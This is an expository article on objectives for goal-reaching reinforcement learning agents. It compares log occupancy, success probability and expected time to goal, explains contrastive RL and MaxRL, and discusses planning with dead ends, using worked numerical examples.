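# Log occupancy, reaching probability and shortest-path distance as objectives for goal-reaching agents

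## Goals, hitting times and discounting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act to collect reward. In goal-reaching problems, the designer wants the agent to bring about a chosen condition, such as a robot arm holding a given pose or a vehicle standing at a given address. The designer must first express this goal as a quantity that an algorithm can maximise or minimise. The agent can maximise the logarithm of the discounted share of time it spends at the goal (log occupancy), maximise the chance that it ever arrives (success probability), or minimise the average number of steps it takes to get there (expected time to goal). The quickest route is best by all three measures if each action has only one possible outcome and the agent can stop at the goal, but the measures can favour different behaviour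 if outcomes are uncertain or the agent may leave the goal after arriving.

### States, policies and goals

The usual model of such a problem is the Markov decision process. At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent is in a state s_t, a full description of its situation, and picks an action a_t. The next state is random, with probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. A deterministic problem is the special case in which one next state has probability 1. As an example of randomness, *SUN* (Yang, Mustafin and colleagues, 2026) introduces grid mazes for testing how agents explore, in which some tiles have a 50% chance of setting off a random movement.

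The agent picks actions using a policy π, which assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A goal-conditioned policy also takes the goal as input, so one trained agent can pursue many goals.

The simplest kind of goal is a goal state g, a single fully specified state. This works on a board or a grid, but not when states are real numbers. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2020) point out in *C-Learning* that, with any randomness in the policy or the environment, the agent then has zero probability of matching the goal exactly, so a reward for exact matches is worth nothing under every policy. One solution is to use probability densities instead of probabilities, and the other is to use a goal region, a set of states that all count as success. In *Survival Reinforcement Learning*, a method for training simulated robots, Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026)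 use a function to extract the features of the state that matter for the goal, such as a robot's position on the floor but not the angles of its joints. The robot succeeds when those features lie within a distance ε of the target. The formulas below use a single goal state; for a goal region, "s_t = g" becomes "s_t lies in the region".

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, write P\*(s) for the highest probability of reaching the goal that any policy achieves from state s, and define a dead end as a state where P\*(s) = 0. Their examples of problems with dead ends include sending a rover to Mars and steering a robot through a building with staircases. The benchmark that Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024) released in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* includes a small simulated example. A four-legged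 robot has to push a box out of its way, and the task becomes unsolvable if it pushes the box in the wrong direction. Dead ends are avoidable when some policy is certain to reach the goal from the starting state. In other problems, every policy carries some risk of failure.

### Hitting time and the discount factor

The hitting time T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches the goal:

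T = min { t ≥ 0 : s_t = g }, with T = ∞ if the agent never gets there.

The arrival time T is a random variable, since the same policy can reach the goal at different times in a stochastic environment. The agent may also never reach the goal, in which case T is infinite. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, each of the three objectives summarizes the distribution of T as a single number.

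(Papers differ over where the clock starts. For Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues an agent that enters the goal region on its very next move has a hitting time of 0, where the definition above gives 1. For an agent that starts outside the goal the shift never changes which of two policies comes out ahead.)

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay, so a reward t steps away has weight γ^t. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.951 at step 5, 0.669 at step 40 and 0.426 at step 85. One reason for discounting is that it keeps endless sums finite. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ). The same expression gives the effective horizon, the time scale beyond which a discounted objective gives rewards little weight, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

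Discounting can also represent a random stopping time. If a run halts with probability 1−γ at every step, it lasts at least t steps with probability γ^t. In *C-Learning*, Eysenbach and colleagues use this interpretation, which involves no reward, to describe a discounted distribution over future states as the distribution of the state in which such a run stops.

When the agent reaches the goal at time T, the episode (a single run of the task) may end, or the agent may go on acting and stay where it is, wander off or fall over. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues note that ending the episode at the goal is equivalent to continuing it in an absorbing goal, which no action can leave. Kolobov and colleagues define goal states as absorbing, so that every action in a goal state leads straight back to it at zero cost. *GCHR* (2025), which concerns goal-reaching agents that learn from little data,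 also assumes that a goal, once reached, stays reached. This assumption is convenient, but many real tasks do not satisfy it, and the hitting time does not measure anything the agent does after T.

### The three objectives

The first objective starts from discounted occupancy, the discounted share of time the agent spends at the goal:

discounted occupancy = (1−γ) × Σ γ^t P(s_t = g), with the sum running over t = 0, 1, 2, …

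The factor 1−γ makes the weights add up to 1, so the result lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 for an agent that starts at the goal and never leaves. In the random-halting picture, it is the probability that the agent is at the goal when the run stops. Log occupancy is the logarithm of this quantity. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to choose actions with high log occupancy, and describes the underlying aim as to "go to that goal and stay there". Many deep-learning agents now train on this objective or a close relative. Bortkiewicz and colleagues, for instance, state the overall aim of their benchmark as discounted occupancy, without the logarithm. For one starting state and one goal, the logarithm does not change which policy is best, since it rises whenever the occupancy rises. It does spread out values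 near zero, and an occupancy of zero becomes minus infinity.

The second objective is success probability, P(T < ∞), the chance that the agent ever arrives. Kolobov and colleagues define it as the sum, over all t, of the probability that the agent first arrives at exactly step t. They call the problem of maximising it, regardless of cost, MAXPROB. Experiments must end, so researchers measure P(T ≤ H) for some stated limit H. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues set H at 1,000 steps. The choice of H can matter a lot, because a slow policy that is certain to arrive eventually may score zero if H is small.

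The third objective is expected time to goal, E[T], where T is the hitting time. In a deterministic problem, the distance between two states is the number of steps on the shortest route. With random transitions the number of steps varies, and *Adjacency constraint for efficient hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2021) defines the shortest distance as the smallest expected hitting time that any policy achieves. If the agent receives a reward of −1 per step and the episode ends on arrival, the total reward is −T, and the value of a state under the best policy is the negative of its shortest-path distance to the goal. *Search on the Replay Buffer* (2019) uses this fact to plan routes between remembered states.

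If the agent has any chance of never reaching the goal, its expected arrival time E[T] is infinite, however quick the successful runs are. Methods that minimise steps therefore assume that the agent always reaches the goal, at least within some finite horizon. *Distributional Distance Classifiers for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* makes this assumption explicit. When every policy carries a risk of failure, E[T] is infinite for all of them and cannot be used to distinguish good policies from bad ones.

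A charge of one point per step amounts to expected time only when there is no discounting. With a discount factor below 1 the total charge is

1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(T−1) = (1−γ^T)/(1−γ),

and the policy with the smallest average charge is the one with the largest average of γ^T. A designer who writes down a step penalty and leaves γ at 0.99 has in fact chosen a different objective, and it needs a name of its own.

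### Discounted arrival value

The discounted arrival value is E[γ^T], with γ^T counted as 0 when the agent never reaches the goal. Only the first arrival counts. An agent maximises this value if it receives a reward of 1 on reaching the goal and the episode then ends. Yang and colleagues use it to score how reachable a goal is.

The score mixes how likely the agent is to arrive with how soon. Since γ^T is never more than 1, the discounted arrival value can never exceed the success probability. It also gives a guarantee about arrival within a fixed time. Runs that arrive by step n contribute at most 1 each to the average, and all other runs contribute at most γ^(n+1), from which Yang and colleagues derive

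P(T ≤ n) ≥ E[γ^T] − γ^(n+1).

For example, a value of 0.856 at γ = 0.99 guarantees at least a 49% chance of arriving within 100 steps, and the true chance may be much higher. A low value, however, gives little information about the chance of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers agents that must reach a target while avoiding unsafe states, describes how the factor γ^T lowers the value on long routes even when the probability of success is high.

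The link between this quantity and discounted occupancy is exact. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, prove that, for an agent that starts in state s,

discounted occupancy = E[γ^T] × self-occupancy,

where self-occupancy is the discounted occupancy of the goal for an agent that starts there. The proof sorts runs by their hitting time. Take the runs with T = h. Before step h the agent is not at the goal, so those steps add nothing to the sum. At step h it is at the goal, and because the future depends only on the present state, what follows is the same as for an agent that began at the goal, except that everything happens h steps later and so carries an extra factor γ^h. The runs with T = h therefore contribute P(T = h) × γ^h × self-occupancy. Runs that never arrive contribute nothing. Adding up over all h gives the result.

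Now suppose the agent cannot leave the goal, or can leave it and never does. Starting from the goal it is there at every step, and its self-occupancy is

(1−γ)(1 + γ + γ² + …) = 1.

Discounted occupancy and discounted arrival value are then equal. The same holds for a goal region, provided the agent stays inside it no matter where it enters. By contrast, an agent that spends one step at the goal and never returns has a self-occupancy of only 1−γ, or 0.01 at γ = 0.99.

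In the simplest case, the agent is certain to arrive at step n and then stays. The formula then gives an occupancy of γ^n and a log occupancy of −n × log(1/γ), a fixed negative multiple of the travel time, so maximising log occupancy is equivalent to minimising travel time. The quickest route also maximises the probability of success, but so does every slower route that eventually reaches the goal, since they all have a success probability of 1.

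### Three routes to one goal

Suppose an agent can choose among three policies from the same starting state, and stays at the goal once it arrives. Sprint reaches the goal at step 5 with probability 0.9 and otherwise gets stuck in a dead end. Detour always reaches it at step 40. Coin flip reaches it at step 5 or step 85 with equal probability.

Sprint's discounted arrival value is 0.9 × 0.99^5 = 0.9 × 0.951 = 0.856, since the 10% of runs that end in the dead end add nothing. Detour's is 0.99^40 = 0.669, and Coin flip's is the average of 0.951 and 0.426, which is 0.688. Because the agent stays at the goal, these values are also the discounted occupancies. The last column of the table gives their natural logarithms.

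| Route | Success probability | Expected time to goal | Discounted arrival value (γ = 0.99) | Log occupancy (γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 0.9 | infinite | 0.856 | −0.156 |
| Detour | 1 | 40 | 0.669 | −0.402 |
| Coin flip | 1 | 45 | 0.688 | −0.374 |

Sprint's expected time is infinite even though each of its successful runs takes 5 steps. Averaging only the successful runs would give 5, but would make any policy that fails often and succeeds fast look better than it is. A 50-step limit would also change the success probabilities, lowering Coin flip's to 0.5 and leaving the other two unchanged.

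Discounted arrival value ranks Sprint first, Coin flip second and Detour last. Expected time reverses this order. Detour and Coin flip tie on success probability, with Sprint behind them. The world, the policies and the odds are the same in every column. The ranking by discounted arrival value holds for γ = 0.99 but not for every discount factor.

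## The case for maximising log occupancy

The main argument for log occupancy is that an agent can learn to maximise it from a record of its own behaviour, with no reward function. Eysenbach and colleagues set out the method, contrastive reinforcement learning, in a 2022 paper. Contrastive learning, an older technique from computer vision and language processing, trains a network to tell pairs of items that belong together from random pairs. In the reinforcement-learning version, one item is a state together with the action the agent took there, and the other is a state the agent may have reached later. The logarithm arises because the raw score of a well-trained network is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities.

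### How the training works

The agent first makes attempts at various goals, most of them unsuccessful, and stores the states and actions in a replay buffer. The algorithm picks a stored state s and action a at random, draws a delay k from the geometric distribution

P(k) = (1−γ) × γ^(k−1), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

and looks up the state the agent was in k steps later. With γ = 0.99 the average delay is 100 steps, and about half of the delays are 69 steps or shorter. Sampling this way gives each later state the same weight that it has in discounted occupancy, counted from the next step onwards.

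The state, the action and the later state together make a positive example. To make a negative example, the algorithm keeps the state and action but replaces the later state with one that followed another, randomly chosen state and action. Negative examples are easy to produce. In a batch of 256 positive examples, each later state can be paired with the other 255 states and actions, which gives 65,280 negatives.

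The critic, the learned function that scores these examples, consists of two neural networks. One turns the state and action into a list of 64 numbers, φ(s, a), and the other turns a candidate later state g into a list of the same length, ψ(g). The score is their inner product, which multiplies matching entries and adds up the results:

f(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g).

The sigmoid function σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) converts the score into a probability that the example is positive. Training adjusts both networks to maximise the average of

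log σ(f(s, a, g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, g⁻))),

where g⁺ is the true later state and g⁻ the random one. The policy trains on the critic's scores. For states and goals drawn at random from the buffer, the algorithm changes the policy so that its actions score higher. The agent then collects more data with the improved policy, and the cycle repeats.

### Why the score is a value

Fix a state s and an action a, and consider one candidate state g. Among positive examples, g turns up with probability p(g | s, a), the chance that a geometrically delayed look into the future finds the agent there. Among negative examples it turns up with probability p(g), its share of later states across the whole buffer. If both kinds of example carry equal weight, the fraction of g's appearances that are positive is

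p(g | s, a) / [p(g | s, a) + p(g)].

The training objective is highest when the classifier's output σ(f) equals this fraction. Solving for f gives the best possible critic:

f\*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

(If negatives outnumber positives, as in the batch above, every score drops by the same constant and all comparisons stay as they were.)

A value function, usually written Q, gives the total discounted reward an agent can expect after taking action a in state s. Eysenbach and colleagues pick a reward purely for the purpose of the proof, which the algorithm never computes: (1−γ) times the probability that the very next state is the goal. Adding up this reward with discounting gives

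Q(s, a) = (1−γ) × Σ γ^(k−1) P(s_k = g | s, a), with the sum running over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Q(s, a) is the discounted occupancy of the goal g. It equals p(g | s, a), because the weights in its sum are the probabilities of the delays. The optimal critic f\* therefore satisfies e^(f\*) = p(g | s, a)/p(g) = Q(s, a)/p(g), which is proportional to the value function for a fixed goal.

The constant of proportionality does not affect which action is best. Suppose the goal has an occupancy of 0.02 if the agent turns left and 0.01 if it turns right, and the goal makes up 0.005 of later states in the buffer. The scores are log 4 = 1.39 for left and log 2 = 0.69 for right. If the goal were ten times rarer in the buffer, both scores would rise by log 10 = 2.30, and turning left would still score log 2 higher.

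The InfoNCE variant of the loss trains the critic to pick the true later state from a set of candidates instead of judging each candidate separately. Adding any amount c(s, a) to every candidate's score leaves that choice unchanged, so the best critic is fixed only up to that amount. Unlike p(g), c(s, a) can vary with the action, so it can distort the choice between left and right. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes c(s, a) towards a constant. Another remedy is to train the critic to pick the true state and action for a given goal as well, as Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) do in *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*.

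### What the objective offers a designer

Hand-made rewards for goal-reaching usually depend on some measure of distance to the goal. In a maze, a measure such as straight-line distance can lead the agent into a wall. Contrastive reinforcement learning needs no such measure, which makes it attractive for robots that work from camera images. In *Stabilizing Contrastive RL*, Zheng, Eysenbach and colleagues (2023) trained a robot arm on a fixed collection of recorded household tasks. A person could then specify a task by supplying one image of the desired result.

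Training without a reward still requires engineering, however. On a simulated drawer task, Zheng and colleagues raised the success rate from 33% to 82% by initialising the last layer's weights within 10^(−12) of zero instead of within 10^(−4). The designer also still decides which features of the state make up the goal.

The contrastive method learns only a ratio, which leaves p(g) unknown but avoids the difficulty of estimating a full probability distribution over future camera images. Eysenbach and colleagues compared it with a method that does estimate the distribution, on a robot pushing task where they varied the goal from one to seven dimensions. The contrastive method did better with four or more dimensions. In a U-shaped maze, where the goal was a two-dimensional position on the floor, the method that estimates the distribution did best.

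Log occupancy also handles failure better than expected time does. The Sprint route of the previous section has an infinite expected time but a log occupancy of −0.156. However, a single start in a dead end has a log occupancy of minus infinity under every policy, so the exact average is also minus infinity and can't be used to compare policies. The problem doesn't show up with a trained critic, because its output is an inner product of finite numbers and is therefore always finite.

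The objective also rewards the agent for staying at the goal. The ICLR blog post *Learning to Maximize Rewards via Reaching Goals* contrasts this with the shortest-path aim of arriving as quickly as possible. Staying suits a robot that should hold a pose, but is less obviously right for one that should ring a doorbell.

Finally, the learned representations contain information about distance, although training provides none. In a simulated building with nine rooms, Eysenbach and colleagues used linear regression on φ(s, a) to predict the length of the shortest path around the walls to the goal. The contrastive representations predicted this length better than representations from a standard goal-reaching method or an untrained network. This result agrees with the deterministic case in the previous section, where log occupancy is a fixed negative multiple of travel time.

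### Results from 2022 to 2026

In the original experiments, the advantage was largest on the hardest tasks. When the agent saw only camera images, Eysenbach and colleagues' contrastive method succeeded less than 50% of the time at pushing an object and at moving a block between two bins, but no competing method made any progress on either task. They also trained agents only on recorded data from a simulated four-legged robot in mazes. The contrastive method, with an added term for imitating the recorded actions, beat all the alternatives in five of the six mazes.

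Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, asked whether the method improves with larger networks, as language models do. Networks in reinforcement learning typically have two to five layers, and the largest critic in this study had 1,024. Increasing the depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 multiplied performance by 2 to 5 on robot-arm tasks, by more than 20 in long mazes and by more than 50 on tasks with a simulated humanoid. Performance often rose in jumps. With 4 layers the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target, and with 16 it walked there upright. In a maze with a wall in the way, a 256-layer agent learned to vault over it.

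This is good evidence that the training method scales, but weaker evidence for the objective. Wang and colleagues found that agents trained by temporal-difference learning, which updates each value estimate from the estimate one step later, did not improve beyond 4 layers. They suggest that part of the difference comes from learning by classification, which is a way of training a critic, not a definition of success. They also scored agents by the number of time steps, out of 1,000, spent near the goal. This score favours policies that reach the goal and stay there, as discounted occupancy does. Depth brought little or no benefit on fixed datasets, where 4-layer networks often had the highest success rate.

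*PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to robots that follow instructions in everyday language. Its model takes in camera images and a written command, which serves as the goal, and outputs movements. Since a sentence never appears as a state in a recording, the algorithm cannot find it by looking k steps ahead. Zhang and colleagues instead weight each moment t of a demonstration that ends at time T by γ^(T−t), so that moments close to completion count most. The inner product of the two representations then approximates the log occupancy of the commanded outcome. They trained the model on 167 billion tokens (units of text, image or action data) and report the best results yet on several simulated benchmarks and on 14 tasks with real robots, with especially large gains on long tasks and unfamiliar instructions.

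PRTS, however, learns its movements by imitating demonstrations, not by maximising this score. The contrastive training shapes the representations that the imitation relies on. The weights γ^(T−t) are also based on the assumption that each demonstration succeeds, so they encode the time remaining but not the risk of failure. The success of PRTS therefore supports log occupancy more as a measure of progress than as an objective.

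### What the logarithm changes

Since the logarithm does not change which choice is best for a single state and goal, it starts to matter only when the algorithm averages scores before comparing them. The policy in contrastive reinforcement learning maximises

the average of f(s, a, g) ≈ the average of [log Q(s, a) − log p(g)],

where the average runs over states and goals from the buffer and over the actions that the policy might take. An average of logarithms punishes a very low value much more than a plain average does.

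Suppose two goals come up equally often and training can lead to either of two policies. The specialist succeeds 90% of the time at the first goal and 10% at the second. The generalist succeeds 45% of the time at each.

| Policy | First goal | Second goal | Plain average | Average natural log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | −1.20 |
| Generalist | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −0.80 |

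The specialist has the higher plain average, but the generalist has the higher average log. This holds whether the numbers are success probabilities or discounted occupancies. Over 100 attempts split evenly between the goals, the generalist succeeds 45 times and the specialist 50, so a designer who values every success equally should prefer the specialist. A designer who maximises the average log accepts five fewer successes to avoid doing badly at one goal.

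The slope of the logarithm at p is 1/p, so raising a success probability from 0.10 to 0.11 improves the average log about nine times as much as raising one from 0.90 to 0.91. Training therefore focuses mostly on goals the agent rarely reaches.

Researchers who train language models face the same choice. A model answers questions that a program can mark right or wrong, and standard reinforcement learning maximises the average success probability over all questions. MaxRL, the method in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026), maximises the average log of this probability instead. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the effect of MaxRL as extra weight on inputs where success is rare. MaxRL requires only a small change to the standard algorithm. The model makes N attempts at each question, and MaxRL divides the summed updates from successful attempts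 by the number of successes instead of by N.

With a limited number of attempts, MaxRL only approximates the logarithm. The exact formula is an endless sum,

log p = −[(1−p) + (1−p)²/2 + (1−p)³/3 + …],

and N attempts capture the first N terms. Keeping only the first term gives back the plain average, apart from a constant. *RL2ML* (2026) builds on this exact match between the number of attempts and the objective. Cutting the sum short limits the weight on hard questions. At a success probability of 1%, the full logarithm has a weight of 100, but 16 terms give about 15. Contrastive reinforcement learning has no such cap, since it gets its logarithm from the critic, but for rarely reached goals the critic has few positive examples to learn from.

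Tajwar and colleagues tested the objective by training a small network to find paths through a million computer-generated mazes. With 4 attempts per maze, MaxRL did better than a standard method for the plain average did with 128. They also trained two language models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on mathematics. There they compared MaxRL with GRPO, a widely used method whose weighting of hard questions lies between those of the plain average and the logarithm. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on all four benchmarks, and was between 2.3 and 19.2 times as efficient where a perfect checker could pick out a correct answer from several attempts. These results make it plausible that the logarithm helps agents learn difficult goals, but the experiments cover only single answers that are right or wrong. The paper leaves tasks with many rounds of interaction to future work and does not test the objective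 on a robot that acts step by step.

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, doubt that the logarithm deserves special status. They show that several popular algorithms each maximise an increasing function of the success probability, such as the logarithm or the probability itself. All these functions have the same best policy for a single question, and also for many questions if the model is flexible enough to get every one right. They conclude that they "do not see a reason to prefer any" function over the plain probability, and expect the best choice to vary by task.

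Their argument carries over to goal-reaching, even where chance means no policy can be sure of success. If one policy can do as well as possible on every goal, it maximises both the average log and the plain average. In the example above, such a policy would score at least 0.9 on the first goal and 0.45 on the second, beating both the specialist and the generalist. The logarithm matters when a limited network or unfinished training forces a trade-off between goals. This also fits an experiment by Eysenbach and colleagues on which goals to use when updating the policy. In theory, the mix doesn't affect the best policy as long as every goal is included, but in the experiment random goals worked best, and goals taken from the same trajectory's future did consistently badly, perhaps because most of them were easy.

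The logarithm has a subtler effect when averaging over actions, because policies often keep some randomness, either to explore or because the training objective rewards it. Suppose an agent can aim for a narrow bridge or take a safe road. The occupancy is 0.9 if it aims for the bridge and steps correctly, 0.001 if it steps off, and 0.7 if it takes the road. If the policy's randomness makes it step off the bridge 10% of the time, the bridge has a higher average occupancy than the road (0.81 against 0.7) but a lower average log occupancy (−0.79 against −0.36), so the logarithm favours the road.

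Now suppose the policy always chooses the correct step, but a gust of wind blows the agent off 10% of the time. The wind is part of the environment, so the critic averages over it before taking the logarithm. The bridge now has a log occupancy of log 0.81 = −0.21, which is higher than the road's. The chance of falling is the same in both cases, but the policy loss is risk-averse only to randomness in the agent's current action, not to randomness in the environment, so maximising log occupancy does not amount to a general preference for safety.

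Some contrastive methods drop the logarithm. Zheng and colleagues aim to maximise the plain average of occupancy over goals. Wantlin and colleagues, whose agent infers a demonstrator's goal and then pursues it, train the policy to maximise e^f plus a small bonus for randomness. Since e^f equals Q/p(g), this removes the logarithm but gives more weight to goals that are rare in the data. Their agent outperformed earlier methods for imitating a single demonstration. However, their experiments varied the pretraining, the choice of practice goals and the method of inferring goals, so they do not show whether dropping the logarithm helped.

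### Whose behaviour the critic describes

The derivation above does not address one problem. The critic learns from data that the agent collected while pursuing many different goals, so p(g | s, a) is the chance of finding the agent at g, averaged over those goals. A designer wants to know the chance of finding it there if it pursues g from now on.

The two can rank actions differently. Suppose an agent wants to reach the kitchen and can take one of two doors. The left-hand door leads to a hall with many exits, and an agent heading for the kitchen through it achieves an occupancy of 0.9. But 80% of the stored trips through that door were heading elsewhere and never passed the kitchen, so the critic learns an occupancy of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The right-hand door opens onto a long one-way corridor that ends in the kitchen whatever the agent intends, with an occupancy of 0.4. The critic therefore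 scores the right-hand door higher, although the left-hand door is better for this agent. The mistake can reinforce itself, because an agent that follows the critic will use the left-hand door even less often on trips to the kitchen.

Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and address it with a proof that requires an extra filtering step. Each stored stretch of behaviour has a goal the agent was pursuing and a state it reached. The filter compares how likely the policy was to produce that behaviour when given the original goal and when given the reached state as its goal, and discards the example if the ratio of these probabilities differs from 1 by more than a tolerance ε. In the kitchen example, it would discard trips whose actions made sense only for another destination. Eysenbach and colleagues prove that with this filter, a finite number of states and actions, and a perfect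 critic, one round of training cannot lower the policy's discounted occupancy of any goal by more than 2γε/(1−γ).

The guarantee is weak at ordinary settings. With γ = 0.99 the permitted loss is 198ε, and since occupancy never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.005. Meeting that condition requires discarding any example whose two probabilities differ by more than half a percent. The paper also reports that filtering can make results worse, and its main experiments omit it. The proof therefore applies to a stricter algorithm than the one that produced the published results.

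C-learning, the 2020 method that Eysenbach and colleagues now treat as a special case of contrastive reinforcement learning, largely avoids the mismatch. It also trains a classifier to separate future states from random ones, but uses temporal-difference learning. For each stored step, it takes the action the current policy would choose next in pursuit of g and uses the critic's score for that action to update the estimate. The critic therefore evaluates an agent that keeps pursuing g, but the algorithm is more complicated and its estimates depend on its own earlier estimates.

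In the comparison by Eysenbach and colleagues, C-learning beat the simpler method on three tasks and lost on others, while a combination of the two was consistently among the best. If the mixture of policies did serious harm in practice, C-learning should have won consistently. On these benchmarks, at least, the simpler critic's mismatch seems to hurt performance about as much as C-learning's reliance on its own estimates.

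## The case for maximising the probability of arrival

Probabilistic planning is the branch of AI that computes policies for problems with uncertain outcomes, usually from a known model of the environment. Researchers often put reaching the goal before minimising the total cost of actions, because a low-cost plan is of little use if it rarely works. The 2008 International Probabilistic Planning Competition scored its entrants this way. It included 15 problems known as Exploding Blocks World, some of which no policy is certain to solve. Each program had a limited time to find a policy for these problems and then ran it 100 times per problem, and the program that reached the goal in the largest share of runs won.

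A designer also needs less information to maximise success probability than to minimise cost. *Heuristic Search for Generalized Stochastic Shortest Path MDPs* (Kolobov, Mausam and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of shutting down a nuclear reactor. To minimise expected cost, the operator would have to assign a cost to every movement of the control rods, every change in the coolant level and, hardest of all, a failed shutdown. The operator needs none of these values to maximise the probability of a successful shutdown.

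In *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009) study the probability of reaching a target before entering a "cemetery" set of states, from which there is no return. Their examples include aircraft that must reach their destination in uncertain weather without colliding, and investments that should reach a target value without first falling below a minimum. They prove that, under fairly mild conditions, some deterministic policy that depends only on the current state achieves the highest possible probability. One condition is that every policy eventually reaches the target or the cemetery. Without it, an agent might wait forever, a problem discussed later in this section.

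### Why expected cost stops working

Kolobov and colleagues' 2011 paper turns an ordinary goal-reaching problem into a MAXPROB problem by making every action free and paying a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. A run then earns 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, so the average reward is the success probability (which is also the limit of the discounted arrival value as γ approaches 1). The best achievable success probability, P\*, is 1 at the goal and elsewhere satisfies

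P\*(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) × P\*(s′), with the sum running over next states s′.

This is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that may follow it. Here, the chance of success from s is the average chance of success from the states that may follow the best action.

When every policy may get stuck, every policy has infinite expected cost, as the first section showed. Giving dead ends zero cost keeps expected costs finite but can lead a planner to choose a bad policy. *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems* (Teichteil-Königsbuch, 2012) describes a small problem where one policy has an average cost of 1.1 and reaches the goal with probability 0.95. Another policy's first move has a cost of −1 and usually leads to a zero-cost dead end. Its average cost is −0.9, so a cost-minimising planner picks it, although it reaches the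 goal with probability only 0.05.

Teichteil-Königsbuch proposes first finding the policies with the highest success probability, then choosing the one among them with the lowest average cost over successful runs. The good policy in the example reaches the goal at a cost of 1 with probability 0.9 and at a cost of 2 with probability 0.05, so its average over successful runs is (0.9 × 1 + 0.05 × 2)/0.95 = 1.05. Averaging over successes alone does not favour risky policies here, because the policies being compared all fail equally often.

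### Dead ends with and without a price

Kolobov and colleagues (2012) divide problems with dead ends into three classes by whether the agent can avoid failure and how bad failure is.

If dead ends are avoidable from the starting state, minimising expected cost still works, because at least one safe policy has a finite expected cost and the planner can pick the policy with the lowest. The only difficulty is that value iteration, the standard algorithm, never finishes. It repeatedly recalculates the value of every state from the values of its neighbours, and the costs of the dead ends grow without limit. Methods that search outward from the starting state can still find the answer, since their cost estimates for dead ends soon rise high enough that the search avoids them.

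If dead ends are unavoidable, the designer may be able to assign a finite penalty D to failure. In the paper's example, a music fan remembers only on the day that they have an expensive ticket for a concert in another city. A chartered business jet would almost certainly arrive on time. A regular flight with a connection is far cheaper, but missing the connection means missing the concert. Since the fan would lose only the price of the concert ticket, the regular flight is the sensible choice, even though it is less likely to get them there on time.

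No finite penalty is large enough for some failures. For a climb of Mount Everest, where every plan carries some risk of death, Kolobov and colleagues therefore set D to infinity. They rank plans by the chance of reaching the summit and use the average cost of successful climbs only to break ties. The paper treats maximising the chance of reaching the summit as minimising the chance of a fatal accident, but the two differ because climbers can also turn back alive. If pressing on through a storm gives a 10% chance of the summit and a 90% chance of death, and turning back gives no chance of the summit, the MAXPROB choice is to press on. The goal would have to include a safe return.

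The ranking of the three routes from the first section depends on D. Suppose Sprint's unlucky runs hit the dead end at step 5 and then incur the penalty D. Sprint then averages 5 + 0.1D steps, including the penalty, and Detour always takes 40. Sprint's average is lower than Detour's only if D is below 350 steps. With an infinite penalty, Detour ranks first, Coin flip second and Sprint last.

### The option to give up

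The obvious way to use a finite penalty is to add a cost D whenever the agent enters a dead end. Kolobov and colleagues point out that a state from which the agent can still reach the goal can then have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose D = 100, and the only action available in a state has a cost of 10.1, a 10% chance of reaching the goal and a 90% chance of leading to a dead end. The expected cost of that state is 10.1 + 0.9 × 100 = 100.1, compared with 100 for a dead end.

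They add that raising D does not resolve the paradox, but this is true only if the action's cost rises with D, as it does in their version. With the cost fixed at 10.1, the paradox disappears once D exceeds 101, though a higher cost can bring it back at any value of D.

Their repair is to let the agent give up in any state by paying D, after which the run stops. The cost of a state becomes

J(s) = min { D, min over actions a of [C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × J(s′)] },

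where C(s, a) is the cost of the action. The agent in the example now pays 100 and stops. This is reasonable if D measures what the goal is worth, because a 10% chance of something worth 100 is worth 10, and the action costs 10.1. By the same reasoning, an agent facing the three routes should not set out at all if D is below about 5.6 steps.

The repair has practical advantages too. Giving up is equivalent to an extra action that has cost D and always leads to the goal, so every state has a sure way to finish and standard shortest-path algorithms work again. The planner also doesn't need a list of dead ends in advance, because the cost of carrying on from a dead end rises until it exceeds D.

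Kolobov and colleagues then prove that every such problem has a threshold for D above which the finite-penalty and success-first criteria have the same best policies. The idea is that, as D grows, any policy with a needlessly high risk of failure eventually has a higher cost than the safest ones. The threshold for the three routes is 350.

At or below the threshold, policies with very different risks of failure may have the same expected cost. In another example from the paper, D is 4 and the agent has two actions. One costs 3 and always reaches the goal. The other costs 1 and reaches it half the time, for an expected cost of 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. The two actions tie, so a planner may choose either.

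The paper offers no principled way to choose D, but guessing worked in its experiments. On 21 competition problems, most of them with unavoidable dead ends, a penalty of 500 produced policies that were also best by the success-first criterion. Solving the finite-penalty version was at least ten times faster than solving the success-first version directly. Raising D to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of at most 1.5, so a designer who wants success-first behaviour can guess high. These benchmarks do not show that a guess would be high enough for other problems.

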